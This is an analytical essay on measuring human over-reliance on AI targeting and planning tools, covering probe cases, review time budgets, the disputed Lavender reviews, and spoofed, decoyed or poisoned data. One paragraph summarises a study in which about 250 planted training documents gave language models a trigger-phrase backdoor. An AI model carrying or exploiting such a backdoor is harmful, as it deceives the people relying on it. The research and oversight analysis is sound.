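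The reports are not solid enough to outweigh the experiments. Fortune (2024) could not verify the accounts, which came from unnamed sources, and quoted the Israeli military's denial that it uses AI to identify terrorist operatives. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had agreed to accept. Casualty counts can't settle the matter either, because they don't show who followed what advice. This applies to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, where *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the deaths at 157 or more.

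Still, the experiments and the reports could both be right, because they describe people in very different situations.

Much of the over-reliance an auditor measures may result from orders. If commanders decide that a certain confidence score is good enough and tell operators to approve everything above it, operators who approve quickly are following orders. An auditor who filled in the two-by-two table would find over-reliance, but retraining the operators wouldn't reduce it, because the commanders set the wrong threshold. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point about standard procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than is warranted.

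Repetition could matter as much. The West Point and Australian participants made ten or twelve decisions each, too few to develop the complacency that sets in when a system is steadily accurate. An analyst who has approved 500 good recommendations this month is much more prone to it. A heavy workload probably also makes people rely on the system more, since US Army aviators complied more with automated prompts when they were busier.

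High stakes seem to have made the Israeli participants more cautious about the AI, but their approvals would not have killed anyone. In a real operation, operators may worry more about delay, particularly if they believe that rejecting a target puts friendly troops at risk. Responsibility is also different in a real operation, and an article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that people will take less care if they can blame their technological aids when things go wrong.

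Some decision-makers may not know that they are relying on AI. The NZ Herald reported that assessments delivered to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether human analysts had produced the intelligence. Participants in the experiments knew the source and could discount it. A commander who doesn't know the source can't be averse to the AI or biased towards it, and inherits any errors the analyst missed.

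An experiment could help settle this by using the same kind of replica system, but with known right answers, hundreds of decisions per person, and randomly varied orders and workload. Until someone runs it, a commander should measure a particular crew rather than assume that either result applies to it.

### Why override rates mislead

The simplest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that users reject. Software can log it and a supervisor can watch it on a chart, but it depends on both how users behave and how well the system works.

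A crew may override a system less often because the system has improved or because the crew is checking less carefully. Suppose a system issues 1,000 recommendations in a month, of which 100 are wrong. The crew rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, so the override rate is 10 per cent. The next month the rate falls to 5 per cent, with the crew rejecting 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones. The number of errors that got through would be 10 if the system had improved and made only 50 errors, but 60 if it had still made 100.

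The relationship between these quantities is

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

where e is the system's error rate, c is the share of wrong recommendations the crew catches, and f is the share of right ones it rejects. The log supplies only the number on the left. If the supervisor can find out c and f separately, rearranging gives the system's error rate as well:

e = (override rate − f) / (c − f)

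If a crew overrides 5 per cent of the system's outputs, and f, the share of correct outputs it overrides, is 1 per cent, the system's estimated error rate is about 5 per cent if the crew catches 80 per cent of errors and about 10 per cent if it catches 40 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

### Probe cases

A supervisor can measure c and f during operations by mixing probe cases, which are test recommendations with known right answers, in with the real ones. Some of the test recommendations should be wrong, to see whether users catch them, and some right, to see whether users reject good advice. A few probes should contain a problem that the system doesn't flag, because omissions would otherwise go unmeasured. Users should know that probes exist but not which cases they are.

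It takes surprisingly many probes to show that a crew rarely misses errors. If users miss a share p of wrong recommendations, the chance that they catch all of n wrong probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a perfect score 5 per cent of the time is the upper 95 per cent bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. So if a crew catches all of 60 wrong probes, its real miss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes 300 probes without a miss. The bound rises quickly if the crew misses any.

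| Wrong probes shown | None missed | One missed | Two missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 10.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |

These one-sided bounds assume that the probes are independent and equally hard. A user with a perfect score on 20 probes could still miss about one error in seven.

Pooling results across a crew reaches 300 wrong probes faster but hides differences between operators. If ten operators see 30 wrong probes each and catch them all, the crew's average miss rate is probably below 1 per cent, but any one operator's could still be nearly 10 per cent. Pooling across conditions hides differences too. A crew may catch every crude misidentification at noon and miss most of the subtle ones at four in the morning, so the supervisor needs separate counts for the conditions that matter most.

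The main drawback is the time this takes. If a crew handles 200 recommendations a day and one in twenty is a wrong probe, it sees ten a day, so reaching 60 takes six days and reaching 300 takes a month. By then the software, the crew or the enemy's methods may have changed. Replays in an exercise are quicker, but people who know they are being tested tend to pay more attention, so a good score there is closer to the crew's best performance than to its usual one.

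Probes can also change the behavior they measure. If the real system is wrong once in 100 recommendations and probes add another five errors, users see six times as many errors and probably stay more alert. This is useful, especially if users learn afterwards which cases were probes, because war rarely provides such quick and reliable feedback. But a miss rate measured with probes may not hold after the supervisor switches them off.

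Probes in a live targeting system need strict safeguards. The software must make it impossible for an approved probe to reach a weapon or a strike list, and it must withdraw the case as soon as the user decides. An operator who gets used to probes may also dismiss a real contact as another test. For an air-defence crew under attack, probes aren't worth the risk and the lost seconds, so the supervisor should measure performance under that load in exercises instead. Regular but infrequent probes are much easier to justify for a planning staff or an analyst working through a queue of images.

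The biggest weakness of these probes is that somebody has to invent the errors. If every wrong probe is a clumsy mistake and the real errors come from skilful deception, the crew will score well and still be fooled. The formula for the system's error rate would then give too low a figure, because it assumes that users catch real errors as often as wrong probes. Some wrong probes should therefore copy the best deceptions the unit knows about, such as a false transponder reply that agrees with an airline timetable.

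### Measuring trust as it changes

Probes measure reliance, but to check whether trust matches the system's reliability, a supervisor can occasionally ask the user to estimate, from 0 to 100 per cent, how likely the recommendation on the screen is to be right. Asking about a specific recommendation is more useful than asking about AI in general because the supervisor can compare the estimate with a known answer.

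Suppose an operator's average confidence is 90 per cent on right probes and 85 per cent on wrong ones. That confidence barely distinguishes good advice from bad, which is the low resolution that Lee and See describe. If the averages are 90 and 40, the operator can tell the difference and needs only the time and authority to act on it. If the operator still accepts the wrong probes, more training in spotting errors won't solve the problem.

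Comparing users' decisions with known answers matters because users' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. In the Australian experiments, cadets overwhelmingly felt that they had made the right decision even when they hadn't, and they were more confident with the blurred films than with the clear ones.

A supervisor can also use the West Point method in daily work by hiding the system's label on a small sample of contacts until the operator has recorded an answer. This shows how accurate the operator is without help and how often the advice changes their mind. It adds a few seconds per case, so it suits quiet periods better than busy ones. The time users take to accept a recommendation, and whether they open a second source first, can be recorded with no extra effort but are harder to interpret, since an expert may accept a label quickly because it is obviously right.

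These measures are most useful when conditions change. If an enemy starts sending false transponder replies, the crew's confidence should fall for labels that depend on the transponder and stay about the same for the rest. If it doesn't fall at all, the crew hasn't noticed the spoofing or hasn't understood what it affects.

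## Working out how much human checking the time allows

A crew that approves wrong recommendations may lack the skill or the time to spot errors. More training won't help a crew that has 20 seconds for a check that takes five minutes. Before blaming the crew, a supervisor should work out its time budget, which is the time available to check one recommendation, given how many arrive and how many people check them.

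### What the Air Force trials measured

Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the US Air Force's own account of DASH-3, its trial of AI planning tools in Las Vegas in September 2025. Six companies and one Air Force team supplied tools, and American, Canadian and British operators worked with them. The tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for the human ones. On those figures, a commander in a hurry would do better to take the best tool's plan unchecked than to wait for a human one.

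The comparison favours the software in several ways. The 97 per cent figure is for the best tool only, and Henley gives no figure for the others. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the officer in charge, as saying the company behind that tool had reformatted all the briefing material, down to the spreadsheets. Neither account gives the time this took. The people had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and had an hour for problems mostly outside their training, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel. They also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual data, under stress the organisers deliberately created. A planning staff doing its normal job might score well above 48 per cent.

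Neither account mentions a test with stale, corrupted or planted data. People and software worked from the same briefing, and the simulation handled weather so poorly that staff had to announce airfield closures and delays by hand. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations (outputs the AI had made up), but a tool that invents nothing can still base an otherwise sound plan on a false report. He told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

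The published results also omit how long people need to check a machine's plan, and a time budget depends on this. The previous trial, DASH-2, suggests that checking can take a while. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), AI tools produced ten plans in about eight seconds and human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. The mistakes were subtle, like choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and noticing them takes expertise. The U.S. Department of War rated the software about as accurate as people, which is consistent with these mistakes if the human plans had faults too.

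The department also reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at five minutes each would take 500 hours. In practice, the software would pick the few that people see, so reviewers would depend on its ranking as well as on the top-ranked plans.

Fast planning can also leave more time for checking. If a commander must decide within 20 minutes, a staff that takes about 19 minutes to plan by hand has about one minute left to look for mistakes, while a staff with a tool that plans in one minute has 19. The extra time is lost if the commander uses the tool to decide sooner.

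Henley reports that operators' trust grew during DASH-3. One lieutenant called some outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on, which is a sensible way to treat a draft. But that trust is well calibrated only if it grew more for the better tools, and Henley doesn't report whether it did.

### Computing the budget

The basic calculation is a division:

time per recommendation = (teams on duty × hours × share of each hour spent checking) / number of recommendations

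Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations in 24 hours and its review teams do nothing but check.

| Teams on duty around the clock | Time for each recommendation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 10 | 14 minutes |
| 84 | 2 hours |

A two-hour independent check, in which a team goes back to the original sources instead of rereading the system's summary, would therefore need 84 teams working at all times, or about 250 teams on eight-hour shifts. Teams also hand over, take breaks and answer questions. If they spend 45 minutes of each hour checking, the single team has 65 seconds per recommendation, and the two-hour check needs 112 teams on duty.

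These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the work in any real campaign, because analysts do much of the target preparation before the fighting starts. Suppose they examined 800 of the 1,000 targets in peacetime and need only ten minutes for each to confirm that nothing has changed, while the other 200 are new and take two hours each. The total falls from 2,000 team-hours to 533, which 23 teams can manage. This saving depends on the old files still being accurate, or on ten minutes being enough to discover that they aren't.

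The supervisor also needs to know how long an adequate check takes, and can use probe cases to estimate it. If crews see wrong probes under different time limits, the supervisor can plot the share they catch against the time they had. Suppose they catch 60 per cent with an average of five minutes, 90 per cent with nine and 92 per cent with fifteen. Nine minutes is then a reasonable standard, and anyone who proposes a five-minute check can see that crews would miss 40 per cent of wrong probes instead of 10 per cent.

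### Why a budget that balances can still fail

Dividing hours by recommendations gives an average, but recommendations arrive in bursts. Take one reviewer who receives six an hour at random moments, or one every ten minutes on average. Nine-minute checks seem affordable. However, a reviewer can't save up the idle minutes from a quiet spell to use in a busy one, so a queue forms. In the standard model of such a queue, the average wait before a check begins is

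mean wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a check and ρ is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. Here ρ is s divided by ten minutes.

| Average check | Reviewer busy | Mean wait | Still waiting after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% |
| 8 minutes | 80% | 32 minutes | 18% |
| 9 minutes | 90% | 81 minutes | 46% |
| 9.5 minutes | 95% | 180 minutes | 69% |

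Lengthening each check from five minutes to nine makes the wait 16 times longer. If a target is likely to move within the hour, nearly half of the recommendations would then be out of date before anybody opened them. If checks take more than ten minutes, the backlog keeps growing. With 12-minute checks, for example, the reviewer finishes five an hour while six arrive, and falls behind by about 24 in a day.

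The model assumes that the length of checks varies a lot and that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival. If every check took the same time, the waits would be half as long. The waits are also long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty takes days to build up to an average of 81 minutes. A headquarters can therefore complete a one-day exercise without much trouble but still fall behind on checks in the first week of a war.

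Reviewers who see a queue growing will probably shorten their checks. People with too little time work faster, concentrate on the information that seems most important, and leave some of it out altogether, according to earlier research summarised in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009). For a target reviewer, the obvious thing to leave out is a second source that has agreed with the system every time this week, even though the reason for checking it is that it may one day disagree.

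Shortening each check from nine minutes to five cuts the mean wait from 81 minutes to five, which looks like success to a supervisor watching the queue. But if one recommendation in ten is wrong, about 14 of the 144 that arrive each day are errors, and with the invented detection rates above, the number that get through rises from one or two a day to about six. The supervisor can't see those errors on any screen, so short checks become normal and approval becomes routine. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini argue that time pressure, the limits of human thinking and opaque software can together leave people with only a marginal role in decisions over which they formally keep authority.

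### What experiments on time pressure found

Time pressure could make people accept more AI advice of every kind, or make them worse at telling good advice from bad. Some experiments have found that people under time pressure use automation more, and others that they miss more of its errors, but the main research with soldiers found no increase in over-reliance.

Boussemart and colleagues tested whether people under pressure use an automated aid more often. They analysed data from 16 participants, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who matched missiles to missions on a planning display. Participants had five minutes in the easier condition. In the harder one, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan. The odds of using the aid more were twice as high in the harder condition (95 per cent confidence interval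 1.16 to 3.42), and performance did not differ significantly.

Haste may not explain all of that increase, since participants in the harder condition had to solve the problem twice and so had two chances to ask for help. The aid never broke the basic rules on which missile fitted which mission, although its plans were usually not the best possible, so the experiment did not test whether hurried people catch serious errors. Relying on the aid was often a good idea. The best score under pressure came from someone who accepted its plan as good enough and then changed the assignment of a pair of missiles. Several others said afterwards that they should have used the aid but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

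Better evidence on error detection comes from Tatasciore and Loft (2024), whose participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiment, reporting that participants caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. It also describes Rieger and Manzey (2020), whose participants searched X-rays of luggage with 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Time pressure affected performance whether or not people had an aid, though they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Some errors that look like misplaced trust may therefore be errors of haste that people would have made without an aid.

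Salatino and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Participants played drone operators who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 96 per cent of the scenarios where an attack was clearly right, 2 per cent of those where it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones. The researchers report no significant effect of time or advice on those rates. But participants felt less responsible with AI advice (69 against 75, on a scale from −100 to 100) and slightly less responsible with 4 seconds than with 15 (71 against 73).

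Salatino and colleagues suggest that the drop in felt responsibility fits the idea that pressure leads to over-reliance. Their attack rates can't test that idea, because bad advice could push people towards attacking in some scenarios and away from it in others, leaving the average unchanged while over-reliance grew. A test would need to measure how often people followed wrong advice.

*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about a very similar task, does address that question. Cadets and officers again played drone operators, and the AI's suggestions were sometimes obviously wrong. Having the AI made participants more likely to follow wrong recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. This is evidence against the claim that less time always means more deference. The result applies to obvious errors, though, which a person may need only a few seconds to notice. Subtle errors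 like the ones in DASH-2 take longer to find, so lost time should matter more for them.

Even the longer time limit in these studies may have been short. According to the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers judged the 15 morally difficult scenarios beforehand and chose to attack only 20 per cent of the time. If the Brussels participants saw the same 15, as the matching designs suggest, they attacked three times as often as those officers. Inexperience or having at most 15 seconds to decide could explain the gap, but neither study separates their effects.

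The timing of the advice may matter as well as how long people have to decide. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, gave 17 people a drone's view in a virtual-reality headset and about 2.5 seconds to classify each object on the ground as a target or not. An AI assistant coloured the aiming mark red or blue to show its answer. One version of the assistant was faster but less accurate than the other.

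| | Fast, less accurate AI | Slow, more accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues attribute the lower figure to "blind compliance" with instant advice and think that a delay lets people form their own view first. "Blind" is too strong, because participants resisted the false label about half the time; with only two possible answers, someone who always obeyed it would have scored zero. Speed and accuracy also changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from timing. The explanation is plausible, and it would be easy to test by delaying the same label by a second or two.

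### The disputed 20 seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure for a hurried check comes from reports about Israel's Lavender system. In the original wording, quoted by The Washington Times (2024), one source said that human staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing. The reporter had interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers, but that passage relies on only one of them. *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a later article in +972 Magazine, which published the original investigation, attributes the figure more broadly to "intelligence officers".

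According to the same article, many officers checked only that the target was a man, although they knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If so, the check was inadequate however long it took, because it could not detect a male civilian whom the system had wrongly listed. Ten per cent of the reported 37,000 names would be 3,700 people.

The IDF, Israel's military, rejected this account in its reply to the Guardian. It said that Lavender was not a list of approved targets, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and required a separate assessment of the expected harm for each one. The reply gives no review times and no evidence of how closely analysts followed these rules in the first weeks of the war.

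Later reporting adds a stage to the process but does not establish how long it took. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, describes an analyst who vets each recommendation and a senior officer who then adds those that pass to a "target bank". But The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an Israeli intelligence officer who had told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". The Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, also found that the military used another tool, Habsora, to refill the target bank quickly and keep up the pace of the war.

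A time budget shows that a long list doesn't prove reviews were short, so the list's length can't settle the dispute. At 20 seconds each, one person could get through 37,000 names in about nine days without a break. At two hours each, 84 teams working around the clock would need 37 days, which would be a large effort but possible for an army at war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) makes the compatible point that such recommendations could be a useful start if the IDF employed enough analysts to examine each one further.

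The reports and the denials could also describe different parts of the same process. A 20-second signature after another analyst has spent an hour on the file is very different from a 20-second review of a raw recommendation. To tell them apart, an investigator would need logs showing when each person at every stage opened the case, which sources they looked at and when they approved it. Anyone who sets up a review process should make sure the software keeps these logs, because the length of a single approval can make the whole process look more or less careful than it was.

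The logs would also help reduce the workload. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender's model while it was in use. Unless someone corrects the system, it will keep producing the kinds of errors reviewers have already rejected, and reviewers will keep spending time on them.

### What to do when there isn't enough time

If reviewers can't keep up, their commander can add reviewers, accept fewer recommendations, rank checks by risk or slow down. The table applies each option to the reviewer above, who gets six recommendations an hour and needs nine minutes for each.

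| Change | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| No change | 81 minutes |
| A second reviewer shares the queue | 2 minutes |
| Five recommendations an hour instead of six | 27 minutes |
| The riskiest one in six goes to the front | 10 minutes for those, 95 for the rest |
| The same daily list spread over 36 hours | 14 minutes |

A second reviewer helps far more than one might expect, because the two are rarely busy at the same time for long. But it is hard to find people who know enough to catch subtle errors, and a headquarters that borrows reviewers from other posts in a crisis may get people who lack that knowledge. Asking more people to check the same recommendation is even less reliable if they all see the AI's answer first. Baker and colleagues combined their participants' decisions into simulated teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, the teams reached 100 per cent accuracy with the slow assistant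 but only 74 per cent with the fast one, whose false labels tended to mislead everybody at once. The teams were only simulated, and all the data came from the same 17 people, but the reasoning applies to any group of reviewers who see the same AI output.

A stricter filter, such as one that shows reviewers only high-confidence recommendations, shortens the queue immediately. However, it discards some real threats and lets through high-confidence errors, including those that an enemy has successfully planted.

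Ranking by risk moves checking time to where mistakes would do most harm, but the total stays the same, as the table shows. With ten teams and 1,000 recommendations a day, a headquarters could give two hours each to the riskiest 100. The other 900 would then get two minutes and 40 seconds each, instead of 14 minutes. This is worthwhile if the ranking is sound. The ranking should depend on factors such as the number of civilians nearby, the age of the information and whether everything rests on one source. If it were based on the system's own confidence, the system's most convincing mistakes would get the shortest checks.

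Slowing down preserves both the list and the quality of the checks, but it gives the enemy more time. The delay often matters little for a fixed target such as a bridge or a warehouse, which will still be there tomorrow, but it can make a strike on a mobile missile launcher worthless. An air-defence crew under attack can't slow down at all, so its commander has to decide beforehand which checks fit into a minute. Removing human approval would also end the queue, but it would remove the check itself, and nobody should make that decision about authority because of a backlog.

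Whatever the commander chooses, some recommendations will probably go forward after a shorter check than the standard requires. The system should flag each one and show how long the reviewer spent on it and which sources they opened, so that officers who receive it later don't mistake a hurried approval for a thorough one.

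## Checking whether the data can be believed

A reviewer who spends a whole nine-minute check on the system's own summary may not learn whether the data are sound. The software produces the summary and the recommendation from the same data, so the summary will usually support the recommendation even if those data are old, broken or planted. The reviewer has to test the underlying data, and the useful test depends on what might be wrong with them.

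### How data go wrong

| Kind of bad data | What has happened | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Stale record | The world has changed since the observation | An ordinary entry, often with no date in view |
| Missing data | A source has stopped reporting, or never covered the area | A gap, or an empty patch that looks quiet |
| Fault | A sensor, link or program works wrongly | Anything from an error message to a convincing false alarm |
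| Spoofed signal | A receiver has accepted a false signal as real | A clean reading of something untrue |
| Decoy | An enemy has put out an object that resembles something else | A genuine image or radar return with the wrong label |
| Data poisoning | Someone has corrupted the data a model learned from or looks things up in | Normal behaviour, except in the cases the attacker chose |
| Fabricated text or image | Someone has invented a document, picture or recording | A plausible report |

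Several of these can occur together. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier, and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation, describes intermittent faults in the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which recognises friendly aircraft by their replies to a coded signal. One symptom was "stale IFF video", apparently old replies that stayed on the display. The ship had also repeatedly lost Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that one outage that evening lasted about three hours.

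The ship's systems labelled the jets "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the sailors on watch didn't know that the IFF equipment had failed. A missing reply suggests a stranger only if the receiver works, because a broken receiver doesn't pick up replies from friendly aircraft either. But bad data were not the only cause. The U.S. Department of War summary stresses poor joint training and coordination, and the investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. An unlinked database also played a part in the strike on the school at Minab, which the next section examines.

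Missing data do less harm when everyone can see that they are missing. On 9 November 2026, about 20 minutes of interference degraded satellite navigation for about 80 aircraft over the Netherlands and its neighbours, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft*. The Dutch air traffic service thought deliberate jamming was the likely cause. Seven flights approaching Amsterdam had trouble, but all landed safely with the controllers' help. Aircraft that can't make a satellite-based approach can switch to a landing system that uses signals from the ground. In *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, Katola (2026) describes a Finnair flight that broke off its approach to Kuopio because of interference, changed runway and still landed on time.

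Jamming drowns out a signal and leaves a gap on the screen, whereas spoofing shows a false position and leaves no gap. During the war with Iran in 2026, the maritime intelligence company Windward counted more than 1,100 affected ships in the Gulf in 24 hours. Ships appeared to be at airports, on Iranian land and at a nuclear power plant. Windward calls this jamming, but false positions suggest spoofing, and published counts often mix the two. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) includes an account from the vessel-tracking platform MarineTraffic of a less obvious pattern, in which ships seemed to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz along courses they never took.

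A decoy is harder to catch than a false signal because the sensor data is accurate. A drone camera that films a wooden copy of a rocket launcher records the object correctly, and the error is in labeling it a launcher. Ukrainian officials said in 2022 that such copies of American launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

The same thing can happen without any intent to deceive. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how a rocket launched from Norway in 1995 to study the Northern Lights looked to Russian radars like an American Trident missile. The radars correctly detected that its burnt-out third stage trailed it at about the speed and distance of a Trident's discarded first stage, and that the rocket ejected its nosecone at a similar height.

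Poisoned data may not show up in ordinary testing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of language models of several sizes. About 250 documents were enough to make even the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally, so a test of average accuracy would have missed the problem. This was a laboratory demonstration with a fairly harmless effect, and it doesn't show that anyone has poisoned a military model.

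Fabricated pictures are common in wartime. In June 2025, during the fighting between Israel and Iran, BBC Verify examined a widely shared image that supposedly showed an F-35 shot down in the desert. The people beside the jet were as big as the vehicles, and the sand showed no sign of an impact. Better fakes won't contain such mistakes. If a language model summarises posts about the picture, the user reads a fluent sentence about a lost aircraft but sees none of the clues in the image. The model can also produce falsehoods itself. CSET warns that language models may present wrong information confidently and make up justifications for it.

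### Why the system's confidence doesn't fall

A system may report a 97 per cent chance that a contact is hostile, but that figure normally depends on the assumption, not shown on the screen, that the data are genuine. The software has in effect estimated how often contacts with data like these turn out to be hostile. If it doesn't account for the possibility of false data, a successful deception can't lower the figure.

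Image recognition is a good example. Many classifiers give a score to each category on a fixed list, then convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If a picture scores 4 for "tank" and 0 for "truck", the standard conversion gives

e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰) = 54.6 / 55.6 = 0.98

or 98 per cent for "tank". A plywood tank that produces the same scores gets the same 98 per cent. So would a piece of farm machinery, if it happened to produce them, because the list has no category for "something else". A fake could even score higher than the real thing if its builders leave out the mud and camouflage that make real tanks hard to recognise.

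Low confidence is still a useful warning, since blurred or conflicting data often cause it. High confidence is much less informative, because the evidence may be either good or well faked. CSET also notes that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create such settings.

### What a second alarm is worth

Suppose that one object in ten is hostile, and that a sensor flags 90 per cent of hostile objects and 5 per cent of the others. Of 1,000 objects, 100 are hostile and the sensor flags 90 of them. It also flags 45 of the 900 that aren't. The chance that a flagged object is hostile is therefore

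90 / (90 + 45) = 0.67

If a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm, and the two err independently, the chance becomes

(0.1 × 0.9²) / (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.05²) = 0.081 / 0.08325 = 0.97

Most people would act on 97 per cent. But suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that both sensors depend on a compromised feed, which always reports "hostile". A hostile object now triggers one particular sensor with a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92, and a harmless one with a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.24. After one alarm, the chance that the object is hostile is

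(0.1 × 0.92) / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.24) = 0.092 / 0.308 = 0.30

For two alarms, the corresponding probabilities are 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 = 0.848 and 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 = 0.202, which gives

(0.1 × 0.848) / (0.1 × 0.848 + 0.9 × 0.202) = 0.0848 / 0.2666 = 0.32

The second alarm added 30 percentage points when the sensors were independent but adds only 2 now that they share a feed. The reason is common-source error, in which several reports share a mistake because they depend on the same feed or record. Software that ignores the shared feed will still display 97 per cent.

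More alarms from the same feed don't help. When all ten sensors raise an alarm, the chance that the object is hostile drops to 21 per cent. Working sensors each miss one hostile object in ten, so all ten would flag a real one only about a third of the time. A compromised feed makes them agree every time, so unanimous alarms can be a sign that the feed is compromised.

Nobody will know the true chance that a feed is compromised. A 20 per cent chance is high for a quiet day, but much smaller chances still matter.

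| Chance that the shared feed is compromised | Hostile, after one alarm | Hostile, after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 97% |
| 1% | 63% | 88% |
| 5% | 51% | 63% |
| 20% | 30% | 32% |

At 1 per cent, the chance that two alarms are wrong rises from about 3 to 12 per cent. A supervisor who can't decide between 1 and 5 per cent should still use one of them, because ignoring the question is the same as assuming zero.

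A third sensor that doesn't use the feed is far more useful than one that does. In the 20 per cent case, an alarm from an independent sensor of the same quality raises the chance of hostility from 32 to 89 per cent, and no alarm lowers it to 5 per cent. Either result would probably be enough to decide what to do.

The example is unrealistic in one way. A crew would soon notice a feed that called everything hostile, since a working sensor flags only 135 objects in 1,000. An enemy is more likely to corrupt a few reports, or to make hostile aircraft look harmless. If the compromised feed always reports "not hostile" instead, a contact that neither sensor flags has a 2.4 per cent chance of being hostile, about 20 times the 0.12 per cent that the crew would calculate if it trusted the feed. That may still be low enough for the crew to hold fire, but it would need to keep watching the contact.

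Ship tracking has the same weakness. Ships broadcast their positions through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which gets each position from the ship's own GPS receiver. If that receiver is spoofed, the ship broadcasts a false position, which other ships then pick up, as navigation researcher Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*. Even if a captain sees 50 vessels reporting from 50 transmitters, a single spoofing signal could have misplaced them all. UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) adds that spoofing has made ships appear to move in circles even when they were stationary.

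### Age and provenance

When time is short, it makes sense to start with the quickest checks. That usually means checking the record's age first, because reading a date takes a few seconds and an old date can make the other checks pointless.

The relevant date for a record is when the observation was made. A fused record may instead show when it was last updated, even if the update only copied a month-old photograph into a new file. How quickly a record goes out of date depends on what it describes. A lorry driving at 60 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away ten minutes after a drone films it. A building stays where it is, but its use may change, so an old record with the right coordinates can still be wrong about what the building is used for.

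The next check is provenance, the record of where the data came from, when, and what was done to them. For a photograph, the reviewer wants to know which camera took it, who handled it, and whether software cropped, sharpened or translated anything in it. *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes a technical standard for attaching this history to images, video, audio and text. The standard is most mature for images and least tested for text, which is a drawback for any staff that works mainly from written reports.

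The standard relies on digital signatures. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file and its history, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes even one pixel afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches and the check fails. Because people can strip the history from a file, the guidance also recommends a watermark and a database of fingerprints so that users can find it again.

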